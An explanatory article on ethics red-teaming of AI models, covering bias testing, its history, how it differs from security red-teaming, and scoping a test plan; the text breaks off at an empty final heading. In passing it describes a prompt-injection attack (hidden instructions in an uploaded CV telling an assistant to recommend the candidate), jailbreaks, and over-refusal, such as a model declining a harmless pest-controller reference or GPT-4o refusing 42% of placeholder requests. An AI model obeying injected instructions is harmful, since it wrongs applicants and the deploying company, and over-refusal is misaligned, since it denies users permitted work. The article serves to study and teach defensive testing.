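# Ethics red-teaming of AI models: finding biased and harmful outputs and retraining on them

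## What ethics red-teaming is and where it came from

Ethics red-teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make an AI model produce biased, demeaning or otherwise harmful output, and using the results to change the model. Testers give the model a prompt, read its response and adjust the next prompt based on it. The developer then retrains the model on the failures or adds another safeguard, and the testers try again.

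Ethics red-teaming is deliberately trying to make an AI model produce biased or harmful outputs, whether or not the people doing it use that name. Suppose a company sells an assistant that uses a language model (an AI system that generates text) to draft interview feedback and references for job applicants. Before the launch, a handful of people spend two weeks trying to make it write something that would wrong an applicant. One of them submits the same CV under different names, and another poses as a manager with a grudge.

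### From war games to chatbots

The "red" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and says red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in the Cold War. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term's formal use to the 1960s. These accounts are compatible if the US military coined the term using the Prussian colours. The idea of having someone on your own side argue against you is older. Gillespie and colleagues mention the Devil's Advocate, whom the Catholic Church appointed from the thirteenth century to find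 flaws in the case for a proposed saint.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, computer security borrowed the method in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began sending independent evaluators to attack classified systems as an intruder would. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines a red team similarly in its glossary, as a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation so that the defenders can learn from the attacks that succeed.

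The move to AI began around 2018. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending red-teaming to AI systems, and Microsoft set up an AI red team the same year. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's team widened the job from security holes to failures such as offensive or false content. In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues ran a "build it, break it, fix it" study, in which people attacked a detector of offensive language and the researchers retrained it on the attacks that worked. In 2022 three large developers described exercises of their own within about six months. Google DeepMind used one language model to write test prompts for another. OpenAI had experts examine its image generator DALL·E 2 for bias, harassment and other risks. Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its models and let them decide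 what counted as harmful. In August 2023, at a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make models from eight developers misbehave.

A security team imitates an intruder because the intruder is the danger. But a language model can harm someone who asks an ordinary question in good faith, and it isn't obvious how to imitate that person. "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users," one practitioner told Singh and colleagues. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners, argues that the field inherited its picture of a threat as a hostile person trying to break the system, and that this picture sidelines harms such as racial stereotypes or the poor treatment of dialects.

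### How a model answers, and why it sometimes refuses

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes in all the text so far: the developer's standing instructions, the conversation, and whatever part of the answer already exists. From this it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability is

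pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose that, partway through a reference, "reliable" scores two points higher than "quiet". At a temperature of 1, "reliable" is about seven times as likely to come next. At 0.5 it is about 55 times as likely, and at 2 less than three times. The model uses whichever word is drawn in every later calculation, so one early difference can change the rest of the reference. This is why the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. Lowering the temperature towards zero removes most of the variation, but often not all, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word is chosen when two scores are nearly equal.

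Because of this randomness, a tester can easily miss a harmful response. If a prompt draws one on 2% of runs, someone who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and someone who tries it a hundred times still has about a 13% chance. The settings also matter. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that in early work on GPT-2, a 2019 model, the share of prompts that led to toxic text ranged from 4.3% to 6.1%, depending on the form of the prompt and the temperature. We can infer little about current models from rates that old, but the dependence on settings remains.

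After its initial training on huge quantities of text, a model will continue a prompt in whatever way that text makes probable, which can include insults. Developers therefore train it further. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) names the two usual methods, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want, including polite refusals, and adjust the model's parameters to make such responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores often come from a preference model, which is trained on human choices between two responses.

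Both methods give the model a tendency to refuse prompts that resemble those it refused in training, but neither guarantees a refusal. The model may answer a request in unusual wording, or in a language that was rare in the safety training, even if it would refuse the same request in plain English. A jailbreak is an input that someone builds to exploit this. The model can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. An example would be the invented assistant declining to write a reference for a pest controller because the request mentions poison. Many newer models generate reasoning before they answer, and some developers train them to work through written safety rules in that reasoning, but the models produce it by the same random sampling as the rest of their output.

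Google also puts filters outside the model, which block or redirect text after the model has produced it. A tester who has only the finished product sees the combined effect of the model and the filters, and may not be able to tell which one failed.

### What testers look for

Most of the failures that ethics red-teaming looks for fall into four kinds, and the invented assistant could produce all of them. Demeaning or hateful content, such as feedback to a rejected applicant that makes fun of her accent, is the easiest to recognise. Unequal treatment of groups can be hard to notice when the wording is polite, as when references for men focus on leadership while references for women with the same record focus on how pleasant they are to work with. The assistant would give harmful advice to a vulnerable user if an applicant mentioned that his anxiety medicine makes him drowsy and it told him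 to skip the medicine before interviews. It would help with wrongdoing if a manager turned someone down because she is pregnant and it supplied a respectable-sounding false reason to put in the letter.

In these examples, only the manager means any harm. Gillespie and colleagues note that users may draw hateful or biased responses out of a model on purpose or by accident, and a team that tests only for malicious use will miss the accidental cases. Developers' own lists of harms have more than four entries and look much like the lists that social media companies drew up for moderating posts, with headings such as hate speech, harassment, self-harm and misinformation.

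Showing that an output is harmful takes different evidence from showing that it is biased. A reviewer can judge the joke about the accent a failure by checking it against the safety policy (the written rules on which outputs count as failures), without reading any other output. A job reference that calls a woman pleasant to work with is harder to judge, because the description may be accurate. To tell whether it reflects bias, the reviewer has to compare it with what the assistant writes about a man with the same record.

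So the tester generates many references from the same CV. Suppose the word "leader" appears in 30 of 100 references under a woman's name and 60 of 100 under a man's. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that wide. Real studies use the same logic. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues, who compared prompts in African American English with prompts in Standard American English and found that models assigned speakers of African American English lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments. A single response is enough to show bias only in crude cases, such as when it declares women unfit to manage.

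Confusing individual outputs with patterns across many outputs can do damage. One picture of a white male chief executive is unobjectionable, but a generator that depicts every chief executive that way is biased. Singh and colleagues report that Google tried to correct such bias by silently adding words about diversity to users' prompts. This addressed the pattern but made some individual images wrong. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era.

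### An unsettled name and a revoked definition

Ethics red-teaming is also called sociotechnical red-teaming, responsible-AI red-teaming, content-safety red-teaming and, very often, just "red-teaming". Google calls its group the Content Adversarial Red Team and says it ran more than 350 exercises in 2025, across text, audio, images and video. Singh and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its safety document for GPT-4, thought "stress-testing" or "boundary-testing" might be a better description. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's entry on *Red Teaming* comes closest to the ethical sense, since it lists fairness and human rights among the things the practice protects.

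Some security professionals object to ethicists using the term "red-teaming". One industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the security community gets "really salty" about it and says that work on fairness and transparency is "not really red-teaming".

For a while, the United States government's official definition of AI red-teaming included testing for discrimination. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and its examples of flaws began with "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out how far this departed from security usage, since the definition covered more than security and did not strictly require anyone to act as an attacker. Feffer and colleagues found it too vague to use in regulation because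 it left open which behaviours such tests can catch, who besides the developers should take part, and what should happen to the results.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The definition lost its legal force, but the practice seems to have continued, since Google ran 350 exercises that year. The European Union's AI Act, which Singh and colleagues also discuss, requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to disclose what adversarial testing they do.

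### How it differs from a benchmark and an audit

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, so its scores can be compared across models and anyone can run it again next year. A red-team exercise gives up that comparability so that testers can follow a hunch. If the invented assistant responds slightly negatively to an applicant with a gap in her employment, a tester can spend the afternoon on employment gaps, which a fixed list would not allow. Google's guidance separates standardised evaluations from the work of specialist red teams. The company's progress report describes the red teams' work as "unstructured", whereas the executive order uses the word "structured". Both words are partly right, because the exercise needs a plan that leaves room for surprises.

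Red-teaming and benchmarking still overlap. Testers save the prompts that worked, researchers publish them, and other people run the fixed set against other models as a benchmark of old attacks. The set remains useful for comparing models, but testers can no longer use it to discover kinds of failure that its makers did not think of.

An audit judges whether a system meets a standard set beforehand. An auditor of the invented assistant might ask whether its references for men and women stay within an agreed margin of each other, and whether the company kept the records it promised to keep. Red-team testers have no fixed list of checks to complete. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. Staff who expect to be judged have a motive to keep quiet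 about the part of the system that worries them.

A red team also cannot certify a model, as an audit might. According to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot show that none does. Testers can miss a failure that occurs only 2% of the time, and they can never try every possible prompt. Critics dispute how much red-teaming is worth given this limit, but a demonstrated weakness does at least give the developer something specific to fix.

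### The cycle

Singh and colleagues found that most exercises on generative AI take four steps. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence to reduce misbehaviour and test future models. The last step takes most of the work and makes the exercise a cycle of probing, judging, recording, retraining and retesting.

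In the invented company, a tester probes the assistant by asking it to write feedback to an applicant who stammered in the interview, and the reply treats the stammer as a sign of dishonesty. A judge then decides whether the reply breaks the safety policy. The judge may be a person, a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. A word list would pass this reply, which contains no rude words. If the judge counts the reply as a failure, the tester records the finding in enough detail for a colleague to reproduce it: the prompt, the response, the model version and settings, and how serious the harm would be. The developer then retrains the model on examples of fair feedback to applicants who stammer. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* also mentions using such results for filters and blocklists.

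The testers then run the original prompt again, many times, and try others involving a lisp, a strong accent and a long silence, since the model may have learned only about stammering. Majumdar and colleagues also insist on checking that the fix has not introduced new problems. They write that without this whole loop, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". In this case, the assistant might now refuse to comment on anyone's speech, even when an applicant for a newsreader job asks it to comment on theirs. The testers would count that failure as a finding too and take it into the next round.

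## How it differs from security red-teaming, and what it borrows

Suppose the company behind the invented assistant also hires a security team. The team logs in as one applicant and tries to make the assistant reveal another applicant's CV or interview notes. It uploads a CV containing hidden instructions to recommend the candidate regardless of anything else the assistant reads, an attack called prompt injection. It also checks whether the program that opens uploaded files is out of date, since an old version may let an intruder into the company's other systems.

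Ethics testers make requests that an ordinary user might make, rather than trying to break in. One tester asks for feedback on the same interview hundreds of times, changing only the applicant's name, and compares the results. Another writes as an applicant who has just had his fortieth rejection and says he can't see the point of going on. She wants to know whether the assistant answers with care or lists his weaknesses.

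CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming Challenges and Recommendations* says a cyber red team usually aims to gain unauthorised access to a specific physical or digital target, and calls the definition of AI red-teaming "fuzzier". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with two ways of protecting a message. A checksum is a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect errors caused by noise on the line. It is useless against someone who alters the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum. Protecting against them requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a medical AI can be secure against data theft and still be unsafe because it is biased. The invented assistant could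 pass all the security team's tests and still write weaker references for women.

### Whom the failure hurts, and who sets it off

Cyber red-teaming mainly looks for harm to organisations, such as financial loss or a damaged reputation, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). A leak from the assistant would hurt applicants, but the company would probably hear about it and be harmed as well. A weak reference hurts an applicant who may never read it and has no other reference to compare it with. She is unlikely to complain, so the company has less reason to look for the fault.

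A model can also produce harmful output without an attacker. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team. They write that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when someone draws it out on purpose, but that most safety research assumes hostile intent.

Accidental harms also add up, even without an attacker. With the 30-percentage-point gap from the earlier "leader" example, an assistant that writes 10,000 references a year for women would leave the word out of about 3,000 that would have included it if written for men.

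### What counts as proof

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that security vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. If a tester logs in as one applicant and sees another applicant's CV, the security team has shown that a vulnerability exists. When a prompt produces harmful content, an ethics red team doesn't yet know how often it will do so, why it did, or whether other people would agree that the content is harmful.

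CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* calls the decision about what counts as a failure "deeply subjective". At one public event, judges worked all weekend to review every report by hand. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues go further and argue that testers partly construct harmfulness through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, rather than discovering it as a fixed property. Security testing differs in degree, since software vendors also argue about how severe a flaw is but have less room to dispute whether it exposed a stranger's CV.

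The number of cases needed also differs. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to reveal a strong stereotype but may not reveal a mild one. Even if the generator drew male and female bosses equally often, a batch of 50 could easily include anywhere from 18 to 32 men.

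*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains the difference by noting that everyone expects machine-learning models to make some mistakes. A vendor learns very little from one spam message that gets past its filter, but a reliable method for getting messages past it is worth reporting. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once, such as the assistant encouraging the despairing applicant to harm himself.

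Both critics and the company can misuse statistics. A critic could pick the 20 worst references out of thousands and present them as typical. The company could reject a sound report by saying the system performs within its normal range, citing figures that only it can see.

### Faults that cannot be patched

In another of Microsoft's cases, an AI video service used an outdated component that let an attacker gain access to the service's internal resources by uploading a malicious file. Updating the component and isolating it from the network fixed the fault.

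One way to patch a biased assistant is to instruct it to ignore gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested one such instruction on five models, asking them to score 60 Japanese-format CVs from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average, and the instruction changed this gap by about 0.02 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap, but this was inevitable because it made the male and female versions of each CV identical. GPT-4o, one of the five models, also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder.

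Real CVs contain other cues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took anonymised CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a predominantly white one. This was enough to bias the models. Karvonen and Marks also tested four anti-bias instructions of a kind that earlier studies had found to work in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite the instructions, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models gave neutral-sounding reasons for their decisions, so reading their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

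Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. They averaged the activations for each of two groups and found the direction in which the averages differed. If u is that direction, scaled to length one, and b is the midpoint between the groups along it, the edit replaces an activation v with

v′ = v + (b − ⟨v, u⟩)u

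where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. Every candidate then sits at the midpoint, at least along that one direction. The gaps fell below 2.5% in all cases and usually below 1%. So this bias can be reduced a great deal, but only by someone with access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet normally lacks.

A fix for one bias can also make a model worse in other areas. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured how debiasing techniques changed a score for the model's overall quality. Techniques aimed at racial bias lowered the score by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 points on professions, which they did not target.

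Some security faults can't be patched either. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and of the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. An equivalent in AI is adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that make a model give wrong outputs. Researchers have studied these for more than a decade with little progress on a general defence. In such cases engineers patch known exploits, add layers of protection, and try to make attacks require more resources. Sinha and colleagues advise treating an unpatchable AI fault as a class, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability.

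The ethics team can adopt the advice about classes. It could keep an open entry for "gender gap in references" and list under it each prompt that shows the gap. Making attacks harder won't help, because a manager who asks for a reference in good faith gets the biased text without attacking the model. An extra layer can still help if it catches the biased text, for instance if someone regularly compares the references the assistant writes for men and women.

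### Where the two jobs overlap

If someone jailbreaks an assistant into writing a racist rejection letter, either the security team or the ethics team could handle the finding, because the method is an attack and the result is hate speech. Organisations have to decide where to send such reports. Google's programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three, and it directs content violations to other channels, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

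Lin and colleagues describe how security and safety problems can cause each other. A prompt injection, which is a security breach, can make a model produce harmful misinformation. An attacker can also exploit a predictable bias, which is a safety fault. For example, if a model screening CVs favours graduates of one college, an applicant who discovers this can add the college to his CV. Work on one problem can also worsen the other, since training a model hard against attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs.

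### What ethics red-teaming borrows

Before a cyber red team starts, it agrees on rules of engagement with the organisation it will test. These rules set the scope of the test, the limits on what testers may do, and their legal protection. An ethics team needs the same kind of agreement. At the invented company, the rules might specify who may read the worst outputs and require testers to use made-up applicants. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect researchers who test in good faith, so an outsider who looks for bias may be breaking the terms of service.

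Threat modelling means writing down who might cause harm, what they want, and how they would go about it. Microsoft's version has five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. It works for bias because the actor can be anyone, and could be a manager in a hurry who asks the assistant for a reference. The weakness would be the model's bias, and the impact would be a worse reference for some applicants. The security vocabulary fits less well. Microsoft's team listed "Defense Evasion" as one of the tactics in its test of how a chatbot treats a user in distress, although such a user isn't trying to evade anything.

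Ethics teams have also borrowed the practice of working in stages. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* describes how Microsoft tested GPT-4 and then Bing Chat, its first product built on the model, in 2022 and 2023. First, more than 20 specialists in fields such as law, security and responsible AI explored the raw model with no fixed list of risks. Later, more than 50 tested the product with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds that targeted particular features and risks. The second group started from the risks the first group had listed and still found new ones, which is a reason to test the model and the product separately.

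Coordinated disclosure is harder to transfer. In security, someone who finds a hole tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. Secrecy protects users because publication would tell attackers about the hole. This reason for secrecy mostly doesn't apply to bias, and there is a reason to publish early. Cattell and colleagues point out that members of the affected group need to know about the bias so they can change how they use the system. The researchers still think the vendor deserves a chance to fix it.

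Many reporting channels also exclude bias by definition. The main international catalogue of software vulnerabilities covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A weak reference letter for a woman falls outside this definition because it leaks nothing and the system that wrote it is running normally. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI faults and found that four accept only vulnerabilities: the forms of Anthropic, Google and the coordination centre CERT, and one of OpenAI's two forms.

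### What each side leaves out

Sinha and colleagues use an earlier review by several of the same researchers to compare 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. They sorted what each paper described into the usual stages of an engagement. None of the AI papers reported any of these four:

- pre-engagement, when the team and the host agree on the goals and rules
- scanning, when the team maps the system to see what it could attack
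- vulnerability analysis, when the team works out which weaknesses are worth pursuing
- exploitation of the ordinary software around the model

The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none of them described an attack on an AI component, whereas every AI paper did.

This shows that the two literatures hardly overlap, but it's weaker evidence about what teams do. Researchers often publish a new attack without describing the meetings that came before it, and companies keep many exercises private. Microsoft's team attacks both models and ordinary software. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations, including the one that found the outdated video component. It's still worrying for ethics work that the AI papers leave out pre-engagement, since that's when someone would have to decide that bias is in scope.

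### The argument for a merger

From this comparison, Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of cyber red-teaming. Security has established procedures, institutions that coordinate disclosure, and well-maintained tools that AI red-teaming lacks. Most AI red-teaming tools are research code. Expanding what security already has would take fewer resources than starting again. They add that cyber red-teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

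Sinha and colleagues also argue that most AI products consist of a model inside many layers of ordinary software. Attackers look for the weakest point in any layer, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software, fails to imitate a real adversary. They call such imitation "the defining feature of red-teaming". To show the effects of poor coordination, they describe a method for extracting a model's training data. The researchers who found it told OpenAI, which patched the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one.

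The opposing view is that AI needs its own institutions because its problems are different in kind from those of security. A panellist in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* described AI red-teaming as "more holistic" because it covers ethics and the system's behaviour as well as security. Some proponents fear that borrowing from security would impose the wrong structure while the field is changing quickly.

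Cattell and colleagues make the most concrete proposal. They want people to report "flaws", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the model. If the vendor rejects a report, the person who filed it could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the vendor's private data. In one of their examples, a hiring model advertised as unbiased might select groups at slightly different rates. Whether this is a flaw would depend on what the developer promised and what error the industry considers acceptable. A security team has no particular expertise in judging this. A weakness of the proposal is that few behaviours would count as flaws if the developer promised little.

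Sinha and colleagues reply that AI and ordinary software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. Adversaries follow "the path of least resistance" through both. Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, and engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. A team will notice either of these effects only if it looks at the whole system.

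### Bias as a test of both positions

The reply is convincing for the hidden instructions in the CV. The attack passes through the upload page, the text-extraction program, and the model, and two separate teams might each assume that the other had checked it. But the reply holds only if there is an adversary. The manager who wants a reference isn't looking for the easiest way to attack the system, and imitating an attacker more realistically wouldn't help the team find the gap between men's and women's references.

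A merged team could imitate ordinary users instead, as Microsoft's does. It would also have to prioritize failures by how often they happen in normal use and how badly they hurt the person concerned. Sinha and colleagues recommend weighing the size of each risk against the likelihood that someone will exploit it, but that would rank a bias that nobody exploits last, even if it affects thousands of people a year.

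Sinha and colleagues' table of mutual responsibilities covers two parties, the host and the red team. The host defines the scope, and the red team puts the host's goals first. This works well when the host is the likely victim. But the applicants aren't party to the agreement and have no say in the scope, and if the company leaves bias out, neither party has a duty to add it. Sinha and colleagues do recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about harm to users, but only if the engagement's goals already include such risks.

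Separate institutions for ethics and security red-teaming would handle evidence of bias better, since they could require proper samples and hear disputes about what is fair. They would do worse on problems that involve both, such as a racist letter produced by a jailbreak, which could end up with the wrong institution or with none. The needs of bias testing argue against a complete merger, but there is still a case for sharing procedures and reporting channels.

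FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, roughly follows this compromise. It accepts every kind of flaw, and an early question asks whether someone with bad intent could use it. If not, the form skips the questions about attackers. It can then send the same report to developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Sinha and colleagues had cited earlier work by Longpre and others as a call for separate disclosure centres. Yet Longpre's group built the form with CERT, which is part of Sinha's institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and two of the form's authors work at CERT. Nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

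## Setting the scope, the rules and the team

Before testing starts, the company has to decide what to test, which outputs count as failures, how widely to test and who will do the work. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, estimates that an imaginary social media company would need 143 person-days to test a new chatbot for eating disorder content. Assembling the team, agreeing on objectives and writing scenarios take 43 of those days, and running the prompts takes 55. The estimate is for a company's first exercise and does not include fixing any problems found.

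### Model, product or organisation

A team can test the bare model, the finished product with its instructions and filters, or the organisation that uses the product. Tests of the bare model show which outputs could reach users if the filters failed, and the results are useful for every product built on that model. But the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee all its uses. According to Ofcom, companies that build on someone else's model often retest it because the likely harms depend on their users. The model's developer may also keep its full test results private.

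Some faults exist only in the full product, so testing the model alone would miss them. Suppose the model behind the invented assistant writes a fair reference for a woman returning from maternity leave, but a filter meant to prevent discrimination blocks any text that mentions pregnancy, so her manager gets an error message instead.

Majumdar and colleagues want an even wider scope. They argue that AI systems can fail because of decisions people made long before writing any code, and that testing the finished model is too late to question those decisions. Their red teams would work at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, it asks how users might rely on the system too much, and during maintenance, it checks whether anyone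 is watching for bias that grows over time. At the invented company, such a team might discover that managers sign references without reading them, a problem that testing the model with prompts would not reveal.

Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the wider scope requires departments to work together and organisations to change, and that the tools for tracing faults across a whole system are still missing. They argue for the wider scope but don't test it, so it's unclear how many more faults it would find. Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat is a good reason to test products but provides little evidence about the other stages. With only two weeks, the invented company should probably start with the product, since that is what affects applicants. It can rerun the failures on the bare model to see which part caused them, and spend a day watching managers use the assistant.

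The law also limits what a red team can test. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in the UK, so Ofcom warns that companies cannot directly test whether an image generator will produce it.

### Turning a value into a rule

Nearly everyone at the company would accept the value "do not stereotype", but two people may well disagree when they apply it to the same reference. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) distinguish stereotyping from demeaning a group (openly devaluing it) and from erasure (denying it recognition). Stereotyping often looks harmless or even kind, and it can do harm even when the trait is accurate, because constantly linking a trait with a group reinforces the group's place in society. So the rule can't depend on whether the text is rude, or only on whether it is false.

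The company might write this rule: a text fails if it gives the applicant a trait, ability or wish that the CV and interview notes don't support, and that people commonly attribute to a group the applicant belongs to. Praise counts too. Ofcom advises testers to add examples that meet the definition and examples that don't. For the invented assistant, they could look like this:

| The assistant writes | The applicant's file | Does it break the rule? |
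| --- | --- | --- |
| "Her warmth will make her popular with clients" | Contains nothing about warmth or clients | Yes, although it is praise |
| "Her warmth will make her popular with clients" | The interviewer noted how kindly she calmed an angry customer | No |
| "He may struggle to learn our software" | He is 61, and the file doesn't mention computers | Yes |
| "He has not used our software before" | He said so in the interview | No |
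| "Her English is excellent" | She has a foreign surname and grew up in Leeds | Unclear |

The last sentence is true, but the assistant might never write it about someone called Smith, so the rule should be to compare many references in such cases.

Two people then rate the same 50 texts separately. Where they disagree, they reword the rule or add the text to the examples. The raters also need a way to record doubt. Kim and colleagues added an "ambiguous" option to a standard four-point scale, and their testers used it for 14 of 82 attempts and rated another 52 as successful. The attack success rate is therefore 63% if the ambiguous cases count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

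Practitioners who spoke to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described other borderline cases. One couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Two were unsure whether a model infringes copyright by supplying an Ed Sheeran lyric. Some responses began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. The rules should therefore specify which country's law applies and whether a response that begins with a refusal can still count as harmful.

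Ofcom also recommends that the company decide in advance what rate of harmful outputs it will treat as unsafe, and that it keep open the option of cancelling the launch. If the company waits until the results are in and the launch date is close, it will have a strong motive to accept whatever rate it found.

### How researchers choose what to test

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners. Twelve had built their own red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to provoke failures, and ten had reused existing ones. The researchers invited equal numbers of each, so these counts are not evidence of which practice is more common.

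Researchers who reused a dataset generally also adopted its definition of harm, some because they had found few alternatives and others because they wanted results comparable with earlier papers. They still made their own choices. One picked mostly prompts about illegal activity, which he considered "most important and most straightforward", over prompts about fake celebrity news. One team that built a dataset about stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

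One practitioner fixed 22 categories of risk before testing, while another, who studied real users' conversations, sorted them into six categories afterwards. Fixed categories keep testing focused but can miss harms nobody expected. Sorting afterwards can catch those harms but depends more on the researcher's judgment. A team could fix its categories in advance and add one for failures that fit none of the others.

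Twenty of the 22 practitioners saw red-teaming mainly as a search through a vast number of possible prompts, so they valued covering as much of it as possible. The number of prompts is a poor measure of coverage. One practitioner said that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in BeaverTails, a popular dataset, are rewordings of the same ones.

The interviews also show that nineteen practitioners tested only single prompts, not conversations. They rarely asked who would be at risk, and tended to imagine a general user instead of, say, a teenager or an older person. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming, although some thought it would help.

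All 22 had a computer science background, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the study is weak evidence about what company teams do. But the researchers had looked for datasets with many downloads and citations, so these choices probably affect many other people's tests. If the invented company just downloaded a well-known dataset, it would get plenty of prompts about bombs and burglary and perhaps none about job references.

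### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the company settles on two rules, one against stereotyping and one against demeaning content, and lists 12 groups of applicants. It wants to try three levels of adversarial effort: an ordinary request, a request with a prejudiced hint in it, and a determined attempt to break the assistant. The assistant has four uses, which are feedback after a rejection, feedback after an offer, references, and replies to applicants' questions. Each combination is a cell in a grid:

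2 rules × 12 groups × 3 levels × 4 uses = 288 cells

At ten dialogues per cell, the team needs 2,880 dialogues. The testers in Kim and colleagues' study needed about 11 minutes per attempt, including documentation. At that speed the grid would take about 520 hours, but five people working full time for two weeks have only 400 hours.

Ten dialogues are also too few to estimate the failure rate in any one cell precisely. If a failure occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in ten tries is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% only when p is about 0.26. So a cell with no failures could still have a failure rate of around 25%. The 24 cells for one group total 240 dialogues, and no failures in 240 would suggest an average rate below about 1.2%. One cell, such as rejection letters to older applicants, could still have a much higher rate than that average.

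The team should cut the most determined attacks first, which removes 96 cells and leaves 1,920 dialogues, or about 350 hours. An expert told Ofcom that companies are less likely to act on failures that appear only after 20 or more exchanges, because ordinary users don't behave like that. The security team will be trying to break the assistant anyway, so the ethics team should keep only a few hostile dialogues, to cover the manager with a grudge. It should also keep some long, friendly conversations, since a despairing applicant may write for an hour without any hostile intent.

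If that isn't enough, the team can combine the two kinds of feedback in the same cells. It should drop groups only as a last resort, because results for the other 11 reveal little about the one dropped. Even the full grid can miss a bias against older women, which may not show up in separate tests of women and of older people. Testing every pair of the 12 groups would take up to 66 × 24 = 1,584 cells. The company can test only a few pairs, and past complaints are a sensible basis for choosing them.

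### Who does the testing

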